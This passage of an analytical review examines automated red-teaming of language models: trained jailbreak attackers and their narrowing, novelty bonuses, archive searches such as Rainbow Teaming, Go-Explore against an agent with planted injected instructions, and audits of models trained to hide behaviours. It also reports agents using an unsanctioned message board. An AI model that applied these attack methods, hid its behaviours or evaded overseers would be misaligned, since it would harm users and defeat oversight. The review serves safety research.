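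The standard method looks for the likeliest failure, so returning 25 versions of one accident is roughly what its designers asked for. Corso and colleagues added a reward for difference. When the search found a failure, they measured how far its paths lay, on average, from those of the best earlier failures, and paid more for a larger distance. With the same number of iterations, the search again returned 25 failures:

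| Kind of failure | Standard reward | With reward for difference |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian comes too close to a car | 25 | 15 |
| Car fails to brake enough for a pedestrian | 0 | 4 |
| Second car follows the first too closely | 0 | 6 |

The car also could have done nothing to avoid the original failures. A reward for difference can't be relied on to fix this, since a pedestrian can walk into a stopped car in many different ways. In a separate test with one car and one pedestrian, Corso and colleagues instead changed the definition of failure, counting a collision only if the car had broken a set of formal driving rules for long enough beforehand. The car was blameless in most collisions found with the standard reward, but with the new one it had driven improperly in every collision, and in most of them for more than a quarter of the run.

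### How trained attackers narrow

Many recent attacking models learn by *group relative policy optimization*, or GRPO. The attacker writes a group of attacks for the same harmful request, and a judge scores the target's replies. The training program then gives each attack an advantage,

advantage = (its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation,

and makes attacks with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely.

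Suppose a large group is half A attacks and half B attacks, with the success rates from before. The average reward is 0.325 and the standard deviation is about 0.47, so a success gets +1.44 and a failure gets −0.69. A therefore averages +0.59 and B averages −0.59. Training makes B rarer even though it sometimes works, and once the attacker stops writing B attacks, it can't learn more about them.

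If every attack in a group fails, the scores are equal, so the same formula gives each attack an advantage of zero and the attacker learns nothing from that group. With a success rate of one in a thousand, about 98% of groups of 16 contain no success.

Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, met both problems in one project at Microsoft. One of their attackers, a model that reasons before it answers, almost never succeeded at first because it tended to flag the task as harmful and censor its own output. They added rewards for the quality of its attack and reasoning, which provided some guidance before any attack worked. After training, it succeeded on 71% to 79% of requests in a single turn against OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Extra rewards like these can separate attempts that would otherwise all score the same, although a badly chosen one could make the score deceptive.

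Bullwinkel and colleagues' best attacker, which held conversations of up to five turns, reached a 90% success rate on one standard set of harmful requests and 91% on another. But training also narrowed their attackers to a few ways of framing a request. They tried two remedies that keep word choice more random. One increased diversity slightly but was hard to tune, and the other kept the wording random but did not change the dominant strategy.

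Tava (2026), in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, looked for the cause of this narrowing. The study compared three attackers: one facing a fixed target, one facing a target that was also learning, and one facing a learning target but learning at half the usual rate itself. Diversity is again the distance between an attacker's attacks, relative to the same distance for the untrained attacker.

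| Target and attacker | Diversity after 12 updates | Diversity after 24 updates | Successful attacks after 24 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed target | 0.50 | 0.52 | 67% |
| Learning target | 0.89 | 0.55 | 84% |
| Learning target, attacker at half rate | 1.00 | 0.71 | 53% |

All the success figures come from tests against the original target, where the untrained attacker succeeded about 4% of the time. Success rose far above that in every run, so the score wasn't leading the attackers away from failures. The attacker also narrowed its range of attacks when the target never changed, so the narrowing doesn't depend on the target blocking other attacks.

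In three earlier runs, successful attacks were more alike than attacks in general after each of the 72 updates. Attacks similar to earlier successes were also 10 to 15 percentage points more likely to succeed. Rewarding only success would favour those attacks, so the next batch would contain more of them.

The attackers mostly abandoned alternatives that still worked. Near the end of the run with the fixed target, between 80% and 92% of attacks began with the same four words. Those attacks succeeded about 60% of the time, but attacks that began differently succeeded about 47% of the time. An attacker can evidently collapse onto one approach even when its options' success rates are much closer than 60% and 5%.

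Each setup had only one run, and two runs with identical settings already differed noticeably after two updates, so the timing is uncertain. The attacks also became longer, which may explain part of the fall in measured diversity. When Tava compared only attacks of similar length, the final figures rose to 0.57, 0.68 and 0.84. The explanation fits the records but isn't proved, because Tava didn't test a different reward.

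### What novelty bonuses change

The obvious response is to reward attackers for novelty. Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, borrowed the idea from curiosity-driven agents in games. They recorded every prompt the attacker wrote and gave the attacker extra reward for prompts that shared few phrases with earlier ones or differed from them in meaning. Another bonus encouraged random wording.

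Against two models trained to follow instructions, this attacker's prompts were more varied and succeeded more often than those of an attacker without the bonuses. Random wording alone increased variety only slightly on one measure and not at all on the other, which agrees with later findings by Bullwinkel and colleagues. Remembering earlier attempts seems to help more than randomness.

The curious attacker, a model with only 137 million parameters, also found 196 prompts that drew replies the classifier rated toxic from Llama 2, a chatbot that Meta had trained to avoid such replies. But the examples that Hong and colleagues print in the main text look silly rather than toxic. The classifier gave a 94% probability of toxicity to a reply telling the user that a language model can't become a doctor, and 51% to one claiming that college football isn't a real activity. A novelty bonus can lead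 an attacker to new mistakes by the classifier as well as new faults in the target.

Bonuses also compete with the reward for success. *DiveR-CT* (2024) argues that strictly maximising the unsafe score sacrifices diversity, so it relaxes that goal to leave more room for novelty. Too much weight on variety also causes problems. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) reports that a diversity reward sometimes produced better and more varied attackers but made training less stable, and some runs produced very poor attackers.

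A more basic problem is that an attacker can earn the bonus without doing anything very different. *PIPETTE* (2026) found that rewording a few attack strategies could satisfy the diversity rewards it studied. *Active Attacks* reports a similar result for two of its comparison attackers, one with a novelty bonus and one using a method designed to sample many different successful attacks. Both scored fairly well on distance between texts, but their attacks converged on a single category of harm.

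The paper's own remedy is to remove the easy failures. The researchers periodically train the target to refuse the attacks found so far, reset the attacker to its original state, and start again. In the two-weakness example, once training had pushed the success rate of attacks on A below 5%, the attacker would do better to target B. The method found attacks in 6 of 11 categories of harm and added only 6% to the training time.

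To compare *Active Attacks* with the older method, which uses the same attacker without this retraining, the researchers trained one copy of a target model on each method's attacks, then tested each copy on the other method's attacks. Of the attacks from *Active Attacks*, 31.28% got past the copy trained on the older method's attacks, while only 0.07% of the older method's attacks got past the other copy. The first figure varied a lot between three runs, with a standard deviation of about 26 percentage points, but averages over four target models were similar, at about 28% and 0.2%. The more varied attacks from *Active Attacks* succeeded somewhat less often against the original targets, which had not been trained on either method's attacks, at about 89% compared with 97% for the older method.

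The six categories also deserve some caution. The printed example for one of them, specialised advice, shows the target answering an ordinary question about how doctors treat tetanus.

Tava's attackers also faced a target that kept learning, but their attacks still became less varied. The two results are compatible. Tava's target received only about 12 small training steps at a time, and most attacks still worked on it near the end, so the attackers could still earn reward easily. Tava also kept training the same attacker instead of resetting it. Retraining the target probably pushes the attacker towards new attacks only if it makes the old ones fail. Outside testers usually can't retrain the target.

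Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CoFiBreak*, changed the bonus instead. They showed that the distance between texts depends mostly on the harmful request and little on the attack strategy. On a scale where 1 means identical, two attacks with the same request and strategy had an average similarity of 0.72. Changing the strategy lowered this only to 0.65, but changing the request lowered it to 0.35. They therefore removed the request's influence before measuring distance. They also had a model label the strategies in each attack so that they could reward strategies the attacker was underusing.

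They also rewarded variety only when an attack was effective enough. When they removed this condition in a small test, diversity rose from 0.26 to 0.32, but the success rate on the first attempt fell from 67% to 41%. The full method, which kept the condition, succeeded at least once in ten attempts on 98.8% of requests. A comparable attacker trained only for success did so on 97.1%, with less than half the measured diversity. So an attacker can gain a lot of variety without losing much success, provided that failed attacks are not rewarded for being unusual.

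### Telling the three problems apart

A success rate can't identify the problem by itself. A rate near zero could mean that the score is flat or deceptive, or that the target is robust. A high rate could come from a search that has found many kinds of failure or only one. These measurements would help to tell which problem a search has:

| Measurement | Deceptive score | Flat score | Exploitation collapse |
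|---|---|---|---|
| Failures found, compared with unguided attempts | Fewer, or no more | About the same | Many more |
| Groups of attempts that all get the same score | Few | Nearly all | Few at first, more as success nears 100% |
| Scores on the way to a known failure | Fall before they rise | Stay level until the end | Usually rise |
| New kinds among each extra hundred failures | Too few failures to judge | Too few failures to judge | Almost none |

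To test whether scores rise on the way to a failure, testers need to know where a failure is. They could plant a weakness in a copy of the target, write a series of attempts that come steadily closer to triggering it, and see whether the scores rise. This is a small version of the correlation between score and distance that Jones and Forrest proposed. The studies of language-model attackers described here measured success and variety but didn't run this test, so deceptive scores could have led the attackers away from other failures.

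Testers should compare how many kinds of failure searches find at equal numbers of successes, because a search that succeeds more often has more chances to find something new. Song and colleagues did this by shuffling each method's successful attacks 80 times and counting the average number of distinct strategies among the first x attacks. For the same number of successes, their attacker used 1.6 to 2.0 times as many strategies as the attacker trained only for success, depending on the target. They took the strategy labels from a different list than the one used in training, so the attacker couldn't do well just by learning the labels that earned it a bonus.

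A search may find only one kind of failure because the target has only one weakness, not because the search has collapsed. Testers can check which is true by aiming some attempts at other kinds, as with the 90 attempts at B. They also need to read a sample of the failures, or they may count the judge's mistakes as new kinds of failure.

The measurements are worth repeating during a search because the problem can change. Bullwinkel and colleagues' reasoning attacker started with an almost flat score, and the same training method later narrowed attackers to a few framings.

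## Whether an archive of past attempts uncovers more kinds of AI failure

Once a trained attacker has settled on one approach, it has little chance of recovering the alternatives. An archive such as MAP-Elites could preserve them by storing the best result for each kind of behaviour. An attack that works 5% of the time is then kept alongside one that works 60% of the time, as long as the two count as different kinds of behaviour. Since 2024, several groups have used this idea to search for failures in language models, and one has adapted Go-Explore to test an agent that uses tools.

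### A grid of prompts

Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024), in *Rainbow Teaming*, sorted prompts into a grid of 100 cells, one for each combination of ten risk categories, such as fraud, and ten attack styles, such as role play. A language model writes the first prompts from scratch. The program then repeats these steps:

1. Pick a stored prompt at random, and pick a cell for its offspring, favouring cells whose current prompt works badly.
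2. Have a language model rewrite the prompt twice, first to fit the new risk category and then to fit the new attack style.
3. Discard the result if its wording is too close to the original.
4. Send it to the target model.
5. Have a judge, also a language model, compare the target's reply with the reply to the prompt already in the cell. Keep the prompt that drew the more unsafe reply.

The judge compares replies instead of scoring them because a search can reach the top of any fixed scale, after which a better attack can't get a higher score.

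Ordinary MAP-Elites creates a child and then measures which bin it belongs in. Here the program picks the cell first, so the rewriting model can't skip whole categories, but the program never checks whether the prompt uses the requested style. A full grid is therefore weak evidence of 100 kinds of attack. When Samvelyan and colleagues switched off step 3, the success rate against Llama 2 rose from 92% to 99%. But the overlap in wording between stored prompts, on a scale where 1 means identical, rose from 0.42 to 0.79, because the search was reusing a few effective prompts in many cells. Exploitation collapse can evidently happen inside an archive even when every cell is full.

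With step 3 in place, about 92% of the stored prompts worked against Llama 2 and Llama 3, and 98% against two less guarded models. Samvelyan and colleagues also tested two stripped-down versions against Llama 2, and these tests are more informative than the rates above. One version ignored the archive and wrote every prompt from scratch. The other rewrote stored prompts, but only within their own cells. The full method succeeded more often than either, so reusing old prompts and carrying them from one kind of attack to another both helped. Because the comparison measured only success rates, it doesn't settle whether the archive uncovered more kinds of failure.

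A second experiment comes closer to answering that question. The program searched for trivia questions that Llama 2 would get wrong and sorted them by topic, question word and length.

| | Reusing stored questions | Writing from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| Average quality of the stored questions | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| Cells filled | 97% | 90% |
| Overlap in wording | 0.50 | 0.60 |

The archive helped on all three measures, but the version without it already filled 90% of the cells, so most of the coverage seems to come from giving the model a list of combinations to work through. The cells that stayed empty were mainly for short questions, which are perhaps easier to get by trimming an existing question than by writing a new one. A filled cell may also hold an unsuccessful attempt, since the archive keeps these until something better replaces them.

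Samvelyan and colleagues also compared their archive method with PAIR, an older method in which a language model keeps revising its attack on a single harmful request. Both used the same model to write attacks on 100 requests. According to one automatic judge, the archive method succeeded on 41 requests and PAIR on 11. According to a second, they succeeded on 7 and 1. The archive method did better under both judges, but changing the judge altered the counts about as much as changing the method. In another test, on cyberattacks, automatic judges counted every stored prompt as a success, while human experts accepted between 80% and 94% of them.

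### More prompts, trained attackers and fixed templates

In *RainbowPlus*, Dang, Ngo and Hy (2025) let each cell hold any number of prompts. A judge estimates the probability that a reply is unsafe, and the program stores every prompt that scores above 0.6. They compared this with Rainbow Teaming on four models with seven to nine billion parameters. Against Ministral 8B, RainbowPlus stored about 10,400 prompts, compared with 100 for Rainbow Teaming. On one set of starting questions, the best RainbowPlus prompt in each cell had a success rate of 96%, compared with 54% for Rainbow Teaming.

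The figure of 100 is the number of cells in the grid. RainbowPlus also generated 20 candidates per round to Rainbow Teaming's one, so it had up to 20 times as many attempts. It stores only prompts that its judge has already accepted, so a difficult cell can stay empty without lowering the success rate, whereas Rainbow Teaming keeps its best prompt for a cell even if that prompt fails.

Dang and colleagues varied the number of candidates in a smaller test, with 50 rounds against Llama 2:

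| Candidates per round | Candidates in total | Prompts stored | Share stored | Success rate of stored prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 14 | 28% | 80% |
| 5 | 250 | 67 | 27% | 82% |
| 10 | 500 | 120 | 24% | 91% |
| 20 | 1,000 | 277 | 28% | 90% |
| 30 | 1,500 | 429 | 29% | 87% |

The program stored about a quarter of its candidates at every batch size, so it found more prompts mainly because it made more attempts. The variety of prompts barely changed. Both methods scored 0.84 against Ministral on a measure of how few words the prompts share, and Rainbow Teaming scored slightly higher against Gemma 2.

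Dang and colleagues also tested RainbowPlus on 400 standard harmful requests and 12 target models. On average, it succeeded on 81.1% of the requests, compared with 77.2% for AutoDAN-Turbo, the best of the nine other methods. RainbowPlus had about ten tries per request, and most of the figures for the other methods came from earlier papers. Against GPT-4.1 Nano, one of the two commercial targets, AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded on 20.5% of the requests and RainbowPlus on 6.0%.

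*Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2025) uses a grid to train attackers rather than to evolve prompts. The grid has 154 cells, one for each combination of 14 risk categories and 11 styles. Four attackers, each based on GPT-2, a small model from 2019, divide the styles between them. The program gives an attacker a category and a style, and the reward is high only if the target's reply is unsafe and the judges detect both the category and the style. This adds a check on the labels, which Rainbow Teaming lacked.

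The archive here is a store of earlier attacks on which the attackers continue to train. The method that Wang and colleagues built on has a single store of the highest-scoring prompts that differ enough in wording, so one easy kind of attack can fill most of it. Wang and colleagues gave each cell its own store, so an attacker keeps training on examples of every kind assigned to it. This should also protect the attacker from the forgetting that contributes to detachment.

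Wang and colleagues report that their system improved coverage of the grid by 27.63% over earlier training methods, and a combined measure of coverage and harmfulness by 25.97%. Those gains reflect the combined effect of the new reward, the division of labour and the sorted store. Coverage counts any cell that contains a prompt, even a harmless one, and the same judge models both rewarded the attackers and graded the results.

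Mitra (2026) gave the search much less freedom in *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety*. Each attack combines one of six ways of framing a request with one of six ways of encoding the text, and a template turns the combination into a prompt. The search filled 36 of the 216 cells in a grid that sorts attacks by framing, encoding and length. The best attacks scored 0.8 out of 1 against GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, but 0.4 against Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

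This problem may not have needed a search. Even with an optional second framing, there are only 252 combinations, and the program sent about 900 prompts to each of these models, enough to try every combination three times. The judge was also crude. It looked for phrases typical of refusals, and Mitra estimates from a sample of 50 replies that it was wrong about 12% of the time. It counted all of Claude's replies as ambiguous and gave them 0.4. A judge that could distinguish partial help from a polite change of subject might have scored them differently.

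Mitra's follow-up, *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026), used a better judge and real harmful requests. Mitra ran the search three times against each of four generations of Google's Gemma models. Between 12% and 34% of the stored attacks drew harmful replies, compared with 5% to 11% of 400 undisguised harmful requests. But the search made about 10,000 attempts, or about 35 for each of the grid's 288 cells, and stored only the best in each cell. This selection would raise the success rate even if the program chose its disguises at random. Mitra credits the earlier study with establishing that MAP-Elites finds more varied weaknesses than standard evolutionary search, but that study reports no such comparison.

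The follow-up is more useful for showing how much measured success rates can depend on the judge and on chance. Its first version counted every reply that wasn't a refusal as a success, which gave rates two to three times as high. A larger judge later agreed on only 34 of 46 replies that the first judge had labelled harmful. In the three searches against Gemma 4, the success rates for copyright requests were 2.8%, 69.4% and 2.8%.

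### Returning to the middle of a conversation

A program can return to a stored prompt just by sending it again, so derailment hardly arises in these systems. It becomes a problem when the promising state is many turns into a conversation or task, because the target's replies vary between runs.

Suppose a ten-turn exchange ended somewhere promising, and each turn has a 0.8 probability of going the same way when replayed. Replaying the exchange live then reaches the same place about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). If the program stops each attempt at the first turn that goes differently, an attempt uses about 4.5 replies on average, so each successful return takes about 42. Restoring the saved transcript requires no new replies, because a plain chatbot has no memory beyond the text it receives, and sending it the ten saved turns puts it back exactly where it was. The program can then sample any number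 of continuations.

Ecoffet and colleagues describe an agent thrown off course by its own exploratory actions, whereas here the cause is the target's randomness. Testers could reduce that randomness, but they would then be testing something slightly different from what users get. They could also let the attacker adapt to each reply and steer the conversation back, much as policy-based Go-Explore uses a learned policy to return to a cell.

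Restoring a transcript can make a failure look more common than it is. Suppose half the continuations from the restored point fail, but only one in ten fresh conversations following the same plan reaches that point. Then only about 5% of fresh conversations would fail this way. The example of the robot and the busy highway had the same problem. Testers can correct for it by also replaying the whole exchange from the start many times and reporting how often it fails.

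An agent that uses tools is harder to restore, because the transcript is only part of its state. If the program restores the conversation but not the files, the agent may have a record of saving a document that no longer exists. In a sealed test environment, the program can save the files, mailboxes and databases too. It can't do this for an outside service such as a live website, whose contents may change between visits. It also can't undo effects outside the test environment, such as a delivered email or a completed payment. In those cases it has to replay the route live or build a simulated copy of the service, which may behave differently from the real one.

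The target model can also change, so a transcript saved before an update is replayed on a different model. Samvelyan and colleagues trained Llama 2 to refuse 1,200 of their prompts, and its failure rate on 300 others from the same method fell from 92% to 0.3%. A new search against the retrained model still succeeded 39% of the time, so the 0.3% figure overstated its safety. Mitra found that attacks evolved against one Gemma generation drew harmful replies from the others only 1.4% to 7.9% of the time. The scores in an archive therefore go out of date with every update. The prompts may still be worth keeping as starting points, but the program has to retest them before relying on them.

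### Go-Explore against a tool-using agent

Bhatt, Wood and colleagues (2026), in *Large Empirical Case Study*, applied Go-Explore to an agent based on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. The agent could work with files, run commands, handle email and use the web. Some of its files contained planted instructions like those an outside attacker might hide there, and the agent failed if it obeyed them. Go-Explore returned to earlier states by restoring saved copies.

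The study separates findings from verified attacks. A finding is any run that sets off a detector, and 70% to 90% of findings were false alarms. A run counts as a verified attack only if the agent reads planted instructions and then immediately carries out a dangerous operation that succeeds.

The archive usually told states apart by what the agent had done with its tools. An agent that refuses a request does nothing with them, so 96% of the attempted intents fell into a single cell. Shrunken screens had the same effect in Pitfall. Bhatt and colleagues tried a more detailed description that included recent user messages. This separates the refusals, but it could also make a reworded request look like a new state when the agent has done nothing new.

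They compared cells based only on the names of the tools with the detailed cells, using five random seeds for each. A seed is the number that fixes a program's random choices. Each run lasted 90 seconds:

| Seed | Findings with tool names only | Findings with detailed cells |
|---|---|---|
| 42 | 2 | 16 |
| 123 | 0 | 0 |
| 456 | 1 | 1 |
| 789 | 3 | 4 |
| 1337 | 3 | 2 |
| Average | 1.8 | 4.6 |

The detailed cells look better only because of seed 42. Without it, both versions average exactly 1.75 findings.

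Bhatt and colleagues rightly conclude from this that single-seed comparisons are unreliable, but most of their other comparisons use only seed 42. The most striking is the claim that extra rewards for progress towards an attack cut findings by 94%, from 16 to 1. The 16 is the outlier in the table, and two of the five runs without the rewards produced one finding or none, so a single finding with them is unremarkable. Using the same seed for both runs doesn't fix this, because the rewards change which states the program picks and the runs soon diverge.

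Neither run produced a verified attack, so at most the rewards reduced the number of findings. In another single-seed comparison, with simpler cells, the same kind of reward raised findings from 2 to 18, again without a verified attack. The study therefore provides no good evidence that such rewards help or harm. Repeating the comparison with all five seeds would have been a first step towards finding out.

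Bhatt and colleagues also ran up to 100 independent agents for 60 seconds each, with different seeds. Without a guardrail (a filter that blocks suspicious text), about 20 agents found four kinds of verified attack. Adding more agents found no new kinds, though the number of attacks kept rising, to 54 with 100 agents. If a fifth kind had turned up in 3% of runs, the last 80 agents would have had a 91% chance of finding it, so any kind they missed was probably rarer than that. But the study names only about five kinds in total, so the count couldn't have risen much further. With the guardrail on, every verified attack was of one kind, because the filter blocked the others.

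These results are little evidence that the archive itself helps. The agents were independent, so the extra kinds of failure came from starting again with new seeds, and 20 agents without archives might have found them too. The study's figures for manual testing and random inputs are typical ranges from the literature, not results from experiments on the same agent.

### Separating the archive from everything else

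An archive like Rainbow Teaming's supplies old prompts to rewrite, gives the model a list of cells to fill, and keeps ideas from different cells available to one another. To find out which of these matters, researchers could run four versions with the same rewriting model, target and judge, and the same number of replies from the target:

| Version | Where each new prompt comes from | What a comparison with the full archive would measure |
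|---|---|---|
| Full archive | Any stored prompt | – |
| List only | Written from scratch for the chosen cell | The value of reusing old prompts |
| Unsorted store | The best stored prompts, whatever their kind | The value of sorting prompts by kind |
| Separate cells | The stored prompt in the same cell | The value of carrying ideas between kinds |

Rainbow Teaming's two stripped-down versions correspond to the list and the separate cells, and are good evidence that reuse makes attacks on Llama 2 more effective. The unsorted store is the most important version for testing whether an archive finds new kinds of failure, because it keeps past attempts but doesn't prevent one kind from filling it. The equivalent test for trained attackers is to replace Wang and colleagues' sorted store with the older single store and change nothing else. *TreeTeaming* (2026), which describes attacks on models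 that read images, includes a related test that replaces a tree of strategies with a flat list. Researchers could also add a version that groups prompts by wording instead of using a grid, as *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (2026) proposes.

A fair comparison would need to count kinds of failure the same way for every version, without favouring the grid. A second judge that the search never used could recheck the successes, and people who hadn't seen the grid could sort a sample of them into kinds.

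They would also need far more runs than these studies used. With detailed cells, Bhatt and colleagues' runs averaged 4.6 findings, with a standard deviation of about 6. If other versions vary as much, it would take roughly 100 runs of each to have a good chance of noticing that one finds half as many as another. At 90 seconds a run, that is about two and a half hours per version.

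## Whether search can find kinds of failure nobody has described

An archive with one cell for every combination of risk and attack style depends on someone having listed the risks and styles. A search could fill all 100 cells of Rainbow Teaming's grid with failures its designers had already thought of, because the program only tries to generate prompts that fit a cell. The judge limits the search too. If it is instructed to look for dangerous advice, it may not flag a reply that misleads the user in some new way, and the search will discard that prompt. A grid of harmful requests would also have had no cell for what OpenAI's agents did during a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the outside evaluator METR, reports that about 1,200 of them communicated on an unsanctioned message board.

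Full coverage also means something different in every study. *AutoPI* (2026), a paper on attacks that hide instructions in the material an AI agent reads, notes that each study of automated attackers measures diversity over its own set of strategies. Even a technique within that set can go largely unexplored. *AutoPI* reports that Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood 150 attempts by a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios, but in only 36% when the attacker had to use one particular technique. The general attacker could have used that technique too, but evidently didn't use it as effectively as it could have.

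### How fuzzers find bugs nobody described

The strongest evidence that a search can find unforeseen failures comes from ordinary software. *Fuzzing* means running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to see whether any of them makes it misbehave. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, describes how AFL (American Fuzzy Lop), a widely used fuzzer, measures its progress. Errors are too rare to guide the search, so AFL looks for new paths through the program's code instead. Its loop resembles Go-Explore's:

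1. Pick a stored input. At the start, these are a few ordinary files.
2. Change it at random places.
3. Run the program and record which path the input takes through the code.
4. If the path is new, store the input.
5. If the program crashes, report the input.

The path is a behaviour descriptor that names no kind of bug. It works well because programs often check their input in stages. Suppose a program crashes only on files that begin with four particular bytes, and it checks them one at a time. A random file has a chance of about one in 4.3 billion (256⁴) of passing all four checks. But each correct byte leads to code that earlier files didn't reach, so the fuzzer stores the file as soon as it gets one more byte right. If every attempt picks a stored file at random and sets one of its first four bytes to a random value, the fuzzer needs on average

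1,024 · (1 + 2 + 3 + 4) = 10,240

attempts. The files with one, two or three correct bytes are stepping stones. If the program compared all four bytes in a single step, a partial match would reach no new code, and the score would be flat again.

Böhme reports that fuzzers from his own research had found more than 100 bugs and over 40 vulnerabilities in large, security-critical programs. By 2018, Google's OSS-Fuzz service was generating about 10 trillion inputs a day for more than 50 open-source projects. These fuzzers didn't need anyone to specify where the bugs were or what caused them.

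A person still has to define failure for a fuzzer, though. Böhme ran AFL with AddressSanitizer, a tool that makes a program crash when an input triggers a memory error. This kind of fuzzing finds bugs nobody has described, but only within a well-described class. It misses wrong answers that don't cause a crash, however much of the program's code it reaches, and most failures of language models are more like wrong answers than crashes.

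### Looking for an equivalent of code coverage

Code coverage is of little use for a language model, because nearly every prompt runs the same code and only the numbers passing through the network vary. *Neuron coverage*, introduced in 2017, instead measures the share of neurons whose output has exceeded some threshold on at least one test input. More elaborate versions measure combinations of neurons.

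In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) tested seven such measures on language models, including BERT, GPT-2 and LLaMa. The measures were fairly good at detecting variety. In 26 of 33 combinations of measure, model and task, coverage tracked how widely the test inputs were spread, and in 30 it tracked how evenly they covered different categories. But inputs that made the models fail added only 0.32% more coverage than inputs that were merely noisy. Using coverage to guide the search raised the number of failure-causing inputs by only 4.56% according to the abstract, or 3.35% according to the introduction.

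Unusual inputs seem to produce unusual activity whether or not they cause a failure. A structural difference between programs and neural networks may matter more. Reaching one piece of code in a program can make further code reachable, so coverage identifies stepping stones. Activating a new neuron doesn't do this, because the rest of the network runs anyway. Ren and colleagues' models are small or old by current standards, and a better summary of internal activity might help more, but it would have to identify states from which a search can reach new behaviour.

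Distances between texts mostly reflect the topic of a request, a weakness that Song and colleagues measured. *PIPETTE* tries to learn the descriptor instead. Its attacker keeps a dictionary of attack strategies and earns extra reward for attacks that the dictionary covers poorly. The program updates the dictionary as successful attacks come in, so the attacker can't keep collecting the extra reward for the same discovery. Like Song and colleagues' method, it gives the extra reward only when an attack works. The dictionary can grow during the search, but a fixed test still determines which attacks count as successes.

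*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes another approach, which gives a model a small amount of extra training on a fixed set of prompts and replies instead of searching over prompts. In controlled settings, this revealed hidden behaviours even though the testers didn't know what triggered them and the training examples didn't closely resemble those behaviours. The paper calls for comparisons with other auditing methods. Someone would still have to recognise the behaviour as a problem once it appeared.

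### Letting a model decide what is interesting

A person reading transcripts can notice something odd without a list of categories. *OMNI* (2023) argues that language models may be able to do the same, because they have learned from human writing what people find interesting, which nobody has managed to express as a formula. *OMNI-EPIC* (2024) uses this ability in a loop that invents training tasks. The program compares each new task with the most similar ones in its archive, and a model decides whether the new task is interesting enough to keep.

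*Intelligent Go-Explore* (2024) also gives most of Go-Explore's decisions to a model. The model chooses which stored state to return to and which action to take there, and decides whether the result is new enough to store. This replaces the original's visit counts, random actions and shrunken screens, so nobody has to define a cell in advance.

*Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (Lu, Hu and Clune, 2025) applied the idea to testing language models. One model, the scientist, is given a sample of earlier tasks and proposes a new family of tasks, written as code that includes a scoring rule. It discards any family that isn't "interestingly new" compared with its nearest neighbours in the archive. Another model, the subject, attempts the remaining tasks, and the program records consistent successes as capabilities and consistent failures as failure modes. Each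 run lasted 5,000 rounds.

| Scientist | Subject | New tasks kept | Tasks kept per 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 1,330 | 27 |
| GPT-4o | Llama 3 8B | 1,395 | 28 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | 2,873 | 57 |

The search found failures that nobody had specified. In one task, GPT-4o had to reverse the words of a sentence, capitalise each one and replace "dog" with "cat". It did the first two but did not replace "dog". The specific task was new, but missing one of several instructions is a familiar kind of failure. The tasks also test what a model can do, and are less suited to finding out what it tends to do when it isn't being tested, such as flattering the user.

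Human raters considered 92.2% of the tasks from the first run clear and valid, and they largely agreed with the automatic judge's scoring, which had an F1 score of 0.86. (F1 combines the share of reported successes that are real with the share of real successes reported, and 1 is perfect.) Agreement was lower on very difficult tasks, which people would also have the most trouble checking. The judge's mistakes more often counted a wrong answer as right than the reverse, which hides failures.

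At the end of the first run, about 20% of GPT-4o's proposals were still passing as new, which Lu and colleagues take as a sign that the search hadn't finished. The last row of the table supports this. With the same subject and number of rounds, Claude kept more than twice as many tasks, including some in areas GPT-4o hadn't explored, such as invented languages. But Claude also judged which tasks were new, and may have been less strict. Either way, the number of kinds a search finds depends heavily on the model running it, so it can't be used as a count of the kinds that exist.

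### Blind spots that judges share with their designers

*OMNI* uses a model as the judge because the model has learned from human writing what people find interesting. But such a model may overlook a failure for the same reason that people never described it. The designers also write the judge's instructions. In Lu and colleagues' first run, the scientist and the subject were the same model, so it could have overlooked its own habits.

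Lu and colleagues recommend using several different models as scientists. How much this helps depends on whether the models miss different failures. If each of three models misses a new kind of failure 30% of the time, and their misses are independent, all three will miss it only 2.7% of the time. If they were trained on much the same text and miss the same failures, the figure stays at 30%.

Researchers can partly measure blind spots by planting behaviours for an auditor to find. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to have one of 14 hidden behaviours each and not to confess to it. An investigating agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

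The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone and 58.0% with its best tool, which had another model write varied text openings for the target to continue without the usual chat format. The gain came mostly from models trained on documents describing the hidden behaviour. It was modest for models trained on examples of the behaviour, and largely disappeared when those models had the stronger training against confessing.

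Tests with Petri, Anthropic's auditing tool, show how much the designers' list can shape the result. Sheshadri and colleagues ran its first version with 106 default seed instructions and gave the agent the most concerning or bizarre transcripts. Overall success fell slightly, to 30.9%. The agent identified models that deferred too much to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17 with chat alone, but it identified a behaviour concerning animal welfare in only 37, down from 60. Sheshadri and colleagues blame the default seeds, which cover a fairly narrow set of situations, many of them opportunities for high-stakes sabotage. Testers can write other seeds, but only for situations they think of.

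Some tools produced good clues that the agent ignored, couldn't separate from noise, or failed to turn into the right guess. The agent also faced a fairly easy version of the problem, because it knew that each model had something to find, and people had described all 14 behaviours to plant them. The success rate is probably lower for behaviours nobody has imagined.

A closer test would withhold a whole category of failure from the people designing the search. One group of researchers could plant several kinds of failure in copies of a model, and a second group could build the search and write the judge's instructions without knowing which kinds had been planted. Comparing the results with those of a search designed with the full list would show how much the list had contributed. The test would still cover only failures that somebody could imagine, but at least the search's designers would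 not be the ones who had imagined them.

### Noise that looks like discovery

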